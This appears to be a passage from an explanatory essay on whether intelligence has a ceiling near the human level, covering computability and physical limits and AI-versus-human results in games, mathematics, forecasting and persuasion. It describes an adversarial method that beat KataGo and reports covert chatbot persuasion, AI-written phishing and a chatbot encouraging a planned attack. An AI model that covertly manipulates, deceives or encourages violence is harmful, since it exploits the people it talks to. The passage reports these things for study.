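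Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers, or some stranger kind of machine, might avoid the limits of ordinary computers. Quantum computers would help somewhat, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm searches $2^n$ cases in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, so it could deal with 100 proposals in as many steps as an ordinary search needs for 50. No known physical process could solve the halting problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains that Deutsch's point that a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical process also covers quantum computers, though the emulation may be exponentially slower. A future machine might therefore answer questions faster than today's computers, but it could not answer questions that today's computers could never answer.

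The halting problem also limits what people can prove about machines. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent machine, because a test that could identify every harmful program could also solve the halting problem. Fox disputes their general conclusion and finds that it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. In any case, developers only need a test that works on the program they intend to run, and they can choose a design that is easier to analyse.

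### Legg's theorem on prediction

Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) uses Turing's trick to find a limit on programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict the next symbol. For any such program, we can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. This sequence isn't much more complicated than the program, because we can generate it by running the program and flipping its answer. So a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must be at least about $n$ bits long.

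Solomonoff induction is exempt from this theorem only because no computer can run it. Every real predictor fails to learn some sequences, and to be more general it must be more complex. Legg also proved that beyond some level of power, no fixed set of axioms can prove that a particular predictor is that powerful. Otherwise a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then run the predictor that the proof described. That program would itself be a very powerful predictor, which the first theorem rules out.

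The theorem means that no program is the best possible learner, and there may always be a longer one that is better. This gives people no advantage over machines. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and whatever learning machinery we are born with has to develop from that. Engineers can write or train much longer programs, although length alone doesn't make a predictor good.

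### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who has as much perfect data as she can use about how people behave in different situations. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to do noticeably better than guessing.

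The proof starts from a learning problem that other researchers had shown to be intractable, assuming a version of P ≠ NP. The task is to decide, from labelled examples, whether a short program could produce all the labels or whether no short program could do much better than chance. Suppose the engineer had a fast, reliable method for learning human behaviour. We could give it the labelled examples as if they were situations and human responses, then check whether the program it produced did better than chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so the engineer's method can't exist.

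In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The examples in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and a method could learn those well while failing on the others. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the resulting patterns are hard to learn. They would also have to consider the built-in assumptions of particular learning systems, which make some patterns easier to learn than others.

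Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof makes the same mistake as people who misuse the No Free Lunch theorem. Language models already predict what people will write far better than chance, although one success can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size. Even a sound proof would show only that machine learning is a bad way to reach human-level AI. It would leave open how far a machine built another way could exceed that level.

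### The limits that physics sets

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information uses energy, at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each one, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires. Computers that never erased anything could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built a useful one.

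Computing speed also has a limit. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum theory and Einstein's $E = mc^2$ to estimate that a kilogram of matter can process at most about $10^{50}$ bits a second. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. If its volume were one litre, it could store about $10^{31}$ bits. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at around a billion degrees, so the figure is only a theoretical upper bound. This bound is more than $10^{35}$ times the speed of an H100.

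Even a gap this large helps surprisingly little on a hard search. The table shows how many proposals each searcher could handle if it had a year to check every combination and each check took one operation or erased one bit.

| Searcher | Proposals |
|---|---|
| A person who checks one combination a second for 2,000 hours | 22 |
| One H100 chip | 74 |
| A computer at Landauer's limit that uses all the sun's output | 181 |
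| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 193 |

An H100 using the $1.31^n$ algorithm could handle about 190 proposals in a year, again ignoring overheads. So on this problem, a better algorithm helps nearly as much as replacing today's chips with computers at the limits of physics. People found that algorithm, and no theorem establishes how many similar ones remain to be found for the problems that matter in practice.

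Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and we can't assume it could cure ageing or restore the climate. Walsh sees no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is close to the limit or that the limit is far above us. The theorems apply to both a schoolchild and a data centre, so they don't show how far apart the two are in intelligence.

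## How far machines have passed people, task by task

Results on particular tasks show more directly than theorems how far machines have passed people. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would "blow past human performance" at few tasks besides chess. They predicted that it would not do so at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. By December 2026, AI had far surpassed people at mathematics too, and had matched the best human forecasters without clearly surpassing them. It had also beaten expert persuaders, though in tests where people were asked to give up very little.

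### Chess and Go

Magnus Carlsen has an Elo rating of about 2,840, and his peak of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest any person has reached. Stockfish, the leading chess program, is rated about 3,650 on the best-known list of computer ratings. With a gap of about 800 points, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, perhaps by drawing two and losing the rest. This estimate is rough, because the computer ratings come from games between programs, and the strongest programs rarely play people on equal terms.

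There seems to be little room to play chess better than Stockfish does. In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth compared the moves of players at many levels with a computer's choices, and extrapolated that a player who never made a mistake would be rated just under 3,600. Stockfish's rating is already higher, so either the estimate was too low or the two scales don't match. Draws are better evidence. When the strongest programs start from the normal position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of computer tournaments use openings that favour one side to get some decisive results. Nearly all games at the top of correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and take days over a move, are also draws.

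A high draw rate limits how far ahead even a perfect player could get. A perfect player that won two games in a hundred against today's best program and drew the other 98 would score 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. The draw rate between programs greatly understates their advantage over people, who make more mistakes. Versions of the program Leela that start without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games, although a grandmaster who lost a knight for nothing would normally lose the game.

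In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a program that plays almost perfectly at two-player limit poker, in which bet sizes are fixed. They calculated that even a perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of the larger forced bet per hand from it. Nobody could play enough hands in a lifetime to notice that the program was imperfect.

Go leaves more room for machines to improve on the best human play. DeepMind rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo points in 2017, against 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. A lead that large implies odds of about 4,000 to one in favor of the stronger program. Weaker Go players can be given a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then one of the best players in the world, took two extra stones against the program Fine Art and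 still lost. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them about three, so either the programs are already close to perfect or the professionals underestimated how far they were from perfect play.

These programs still have weaknesses that no strong human player has. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The same program lost to ordinary amateurs. Its main method was to let KataGo surround a group of the attacking program's stones with a ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested Go programs trained to resist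 such attacks, and found new attacks that usually beat them.

An Elo rating summarises results against ordinary opponents, who don't search for one particular flaw. KataGo is far better than people at Go as people normally play it. But anyone who relied on a superhuman system that an adversary could study, for example in computer security, would need to know about its worst mistakes as well as its average strength.

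### Mathematics

Chess fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory because it rewards fast calculation. Mathematics fits it less easily, because a proof may take years and mathematicians have had computers to do their arithmetic for decades. A proof also involves no luck, so there is no irreducible error. Until recently, anyone who thought people were near the limit could point out that computers had produced few important mathematical ideas of their own.

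In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The conjecture is about how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable grid give slightly more than $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the maximum grows more slowly than $n$ to any fixed power above 1, even $n^{1.01}$. The proof showed that some fixed power above 1 is achievable. Mathematicians had known since 1984 that the maximum can't grow faster than $n^{4/3}$, so the largest achievable power is above 1 and at most 4/3.

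By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had followed. The conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For some of these formulas, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, which guarantees that you can undo the formula within a small region. The conjecture said that you could then undo it everywhere with another formula of the same kind. Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a formula on three numbers that meets the condition but sends different inputs to the same output, so it can't be undone. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The second point suggests that computing speed alone would not have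 been enough to find it.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis had been open since 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a number $x$, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula's error is never much more than $\sqrt{x}$. For a 24-digit $x$, this means that roughly the first half of the digits in the estimate can be trusted.

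People had worked on these problems for 80, 87 and 167 years. It would be hard to argue that those people were near the limit of what a mind could do in mathematics. But we can't tell from three successes how far the machines have surpassed mathematicians, because these are the most famous results of the year, and developers have less reason to publicise the problems their models failed to solve. According to a Yam News report in late November, several of the other Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each, were still open. They included P versus NP and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, although OpenAI had published partial results on the second.

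That conjecture concerns elliptic curves, equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, all of which can be built from a small number of independent ones. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed, not counting a few exceptional ones (at most 16). Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

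The searchers made more progress in three months than people had made in 18 years, but they used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and if they can't, finding another record curve won't prove it. Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen and colleagues have given a heuristic argument that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. AI has greatly extended what people could do with an existing method here, but it has not yet supplied the theory that would tell us where the method must stop.

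In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can often check the result, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In most other work the result arrives late, depends partly on luck, or is a matter of opinion. AI's success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that people were far from the limit in that field than that machines will soon approach the limit in others.

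### Weather and the estimated limit of prediction

In weather forecasting, unlike in mathematics, chaos makes some error unavoidable. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that began almost identically and measured how quickly they diverged. They concluded that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted about two weeks ahead at most. Forecasts at the time reached about ten days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend those forecasts by up to five days.

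AI models now outperform the physics-based programs that national weather services developed over decades. In 2024 DeepMind reported that its model GenCast was more accurate than the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. If two weeks is the limit for useful forecasts, though, no future model can extend them by more than a few days.

Even this limit may not be final. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took another DeepMind weather model, GraphCast, and used the weather that followed to find small changes to the starting measurements that would have produced the best forecast. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have known the changes in advance, so these were not real forecasts. The model may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.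 Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that an AI weather model did not reproduce how fast very small errors grow.

The history of weather forecasting shows that human performance can be a poor guide to how much error is irreducible. During the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and predicted an enormous change in air pressure on a day when the barometer hardly moved. Anyone comparing human forecasters then would have found them all about equally bad at predicting the weather a week ahead, and could easily have concluded that the remaining error was chance, when most of it wasn't.

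### AI against superforecasters

For political events there is no equation from which to calculate the limit. In theory, though, a forecaster's Brier score has an unavoidable part and an avoidable one. If an event has a true probability $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the forecaster's expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error. Only the second term depends on the forecaster, and we can't measure it separately because we never learn an event's true probability.

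The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have seen the answers during training. It generates "dataset questions" automatically from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes "market questions" from prediction markets and similar platforms. Scores are adjusted for each question's difficulty, according to Epoch AI.

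In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, this difference would mean that the model's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters' in late 2026.

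AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. The one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters' score on those questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's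 at 0.059, where lower is better.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that this is parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, although teams consistently do better than individuals. The AI systems answered different questions two years later, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute says is becoming less reliable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some participants also objected that developers enter several systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat a fixed human score by luck.

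Another objection is that the models may be copying market prices. On market questions they see the current price, which is itself a forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on those prices. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

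This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If hundreds of forecasters with different methods all fail to improve on the same price, perhaps the price already reflects nearly everything anyone could know. But Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on one subject, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Before a cut in September 2025, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low nineties. One correct forecast proves little, since the difference in Brier score between 100% and 92% is only 0.0064. If the forecasters keep beating the market, though, some of its error was avoidable.

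### Two close seasons at Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running a live contest. In the spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters and 173 AI bots answered the same 99 questions, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus used a separate set of questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined each group's answers into a team forecast.

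The team score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Probability that bots gave the outcome, compared with professionals |
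|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but the gap was small enough that it could easily be chance. The change between the last two seasons is not significant either. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

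Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. In the spring cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* then argued in July that AI and human forecasters were nearly level. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they don't test people and AI head to head under strict conditions. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but the tournaments helped change his mind. He has since worked with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring cup.

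De Neufville used to think that forecasting depended on judgment people acquire by living in the world. He now suspects that people often use judgment as a shortcut because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so speed matters in forecasting too, even though forecasters don't have to react quickly. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

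### Whether forecasters have reached a limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has not clearly outperformed the best people. *AI and Its Consequences*, an online essay, turned the prediction into a bet with a deadline, giving a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI. AI would meet that standard if it beat superforecasters, or had a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Polymarket on a representative set of questions. The results from ForecastBench and Metaculus look more like a tie. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions.

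A tie is consistent with both views of the ceiling. If people are near the irreducible error, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. Otherwise it should overtake them, but for a season or two the results would look the same. The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was far larger than the change since, which is what a ceiling would produce, but two close seasons are too few to establish that progress has stopped.

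Averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts is one way to look for avoidable error without waiting. Suppose the two teams are equally accurate, but each misses the true probability by some amount and their mistakes are independent. Averaging would then cut the avoidable part of the Brier score in half. If the average did no better than either team, either little avoidable error would be left or both teams would be making the same mistakes. Metaculus found in the spring that a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so at least the individual bots still had avoidable error. Adding bots beyond about ten made the team worse.

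De Neufville also thinks the bots have room to improve. Some can't read web pages that people can, and they sometimes miss connections or are too confident. Their success may not extend to other kinds of question. Alexander gives the example of conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because we never see what would have happened if the other party had won.

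Even if forecasting has a low ceiling, it may be an unusual case. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that AI will eventually become wildly superhuman at most things, just not at forecasting. On this view, doubting superintelligence because AI can't far outperform people at forecasting is like doubting it because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no decisions. The comparison is exaggerated, because some people are much better than others at forecasting, while nobody is good at Candy Land. But performance on one noisy task is weak evidence about tasks such as mathematics, in which chance plays no part.

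### Persuasion

Persuasion is a better test because nobody has a strong reason to think chance limits it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people in four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

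The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. The best could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how well each of their conversations had gone and what the AI would have written instead.

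| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

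The AI's advantage came mostly from how fast it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims.

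Both sides can use this result. Narayanan and Kapoor treated chess as a rare case in which human slowness matters, and persuasion by text now looks like another. But at human speed the AI was no better than the best people, as we would expect if those people were near the limit of how persuasive a few dozen words can be. The restricted AI may have been at a disadvantage, though, because it was instructed to persuade by providing information, which suits long messages. An AI trained to be brief might have done better.

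When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An AI that is persuasive in a dedicated policy discussion may also have much less influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

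### Acting against one's own interests

None of these experiments tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing your mind about a policy doesn't require you to give anything up. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

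That is a large advantage, and the test used real money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a £20 version of it because people often give to charity anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low and the result might differ for larger sums. They also didn't test experienced salespeople or negotiators, or persuasion face to face, where people may do better.

Fraud is closer to the original prediction, and the evidence there suggests that AI and human experts are tied. In 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent 101 volunteers emails meant to trick them into clicking a link. They clicked the link in 54% of the emails that an AI had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for emails by human experts, and in 12% of ordinary spam. The study was small and used models that are now old. Clicking a link is also a minor mistake that people make without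 realising it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were concerned with whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous.

An AI can encourage someone to commit violence. In 2023 a British court jailed Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen after a Replika chatbot encouraged his plan. But the case doesn't show that the chatbot was more persuasive than a person would have been, since people have talked one another into terrible things throughout history.

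The prediction about persuasion still stands as worded, mainly because nobody has tested it. It looks weaker than it did in 2025, since AI has beaten skilled people at every related task that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology, published in September 2025, predates those results. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to persuade people to ruin themselves, so a proper comparison may have to use crime records, for example to compare how much money AI callers and human callers take from victims of the same fraud.

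## What the scaling trends show

If general intelligence had a ceiling near the human level, AI progress should slow down as models approached it. Researchers track that progress by how well models predict text, how they score on a combined index of benchmarks, and how long a task they can complete. None of these measures has levelled off. But a ceiling could exist without affecting them yet, and some of them don't show where the human level is.

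### The scaling-law formula

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout an enormous amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how these predictions are scored. For the sentence "I really like chocolate", the model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

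A scaling law relates the loss to the computing power $C$ that went into training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{floor} + a\,C^{-b}$$

The floor is the irreducible error, and the second term is the error that more computing power can remove. The constant $a$ sets the second term's size, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated $b$ at about 0.05 for language models. At that value, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about a million times as much computing power ($2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$). If the floor is 0.5 and a model's loss is 0.9, a millionfold increase would bring the loss down to 0.7, and a second would bring it to 0.6.

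That estimate came from a formula without a floor. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included one, and their results imply a $b$ of about 0.15, so halving the reducible part takes only about 90 times as much computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes ten years and a 90-fold increase takes a little over three. Long-range predictions therefore depend heavily on the floor, which nobody can observe directly.

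On either estimate, steady growth in computing power should bring smaller and smaller improvements. If $b$ is 0.05, fourfold annual growth in computing power removes about 7% of the remaining reducible loss each year. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted progress well over limited ranges, though simple ones sometimes break down.

### Why a floor on prediction is not a floor on ability

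The floor exists because writers make choices that nobody could foresee. No amount of intelligence would reveal the word after "My cat is called". But a model that reached the floor would have to use every clue in the text, which could require much more ability than the writer had. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes, then write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a reader would have to factorise the product, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

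In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. Models therefore surpassed people at this task years before they could do most human work.

Small drops in loss can matter because most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model raises the probability of that answer from 1% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.0045, even though the new model can solve problems that the old one almost never could.

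### Pretraining loss in 2026

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures, partly to propose loss as a measure for agreed limits on AI development. He argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The last column of the table converts his figures into the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token.

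| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a given thousand-token passage about $10^{65}$ times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

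OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth in computing power, the loss should fall more slowly over time.

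One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it succeeded, two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. If so, the new pace will probably not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. Raschka wants the losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, or estimate the floor.

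These data show no sign of levelling off. Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, have been falling too. But these curves could not show a bend near human-level ability, because a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training.

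The most important of those stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

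The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each model in the table had the highest score yet when it came out.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extrapolating the trend gave a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164.5 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score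 a week later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for older models. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. None of the eight kinds of curve levels off at a maximum, though those made of two straight lines could have shown a slowdown.

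A sudden speed-up in AI progress could come from a new method whose effect will run out, or from AI helping to develop better AI, which could continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR report which found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much. He suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If he is right, these speed-ups give no reason to expect another at either company.

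The index shows no bend near the human level, although nobody can mark that level on it because it doesn't include people. The Policy Lab's four-axis version does include people, and the overall index kept rising as models overtook every human group in scientific knowledge.

The index could also flatten even if ability has no ceiling. Once the best models answer every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer show which is better, and someone has to write a harder benchmark with answers that people know or can check. A straight line doesn't prove steady progress either. As Ord explained, the same improvement can look steady on one scale and explosive or capped on another.

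### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reported in early 2026 that it was doubling about every three and a half months for newer models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, measured on a new and harder set of tasks.

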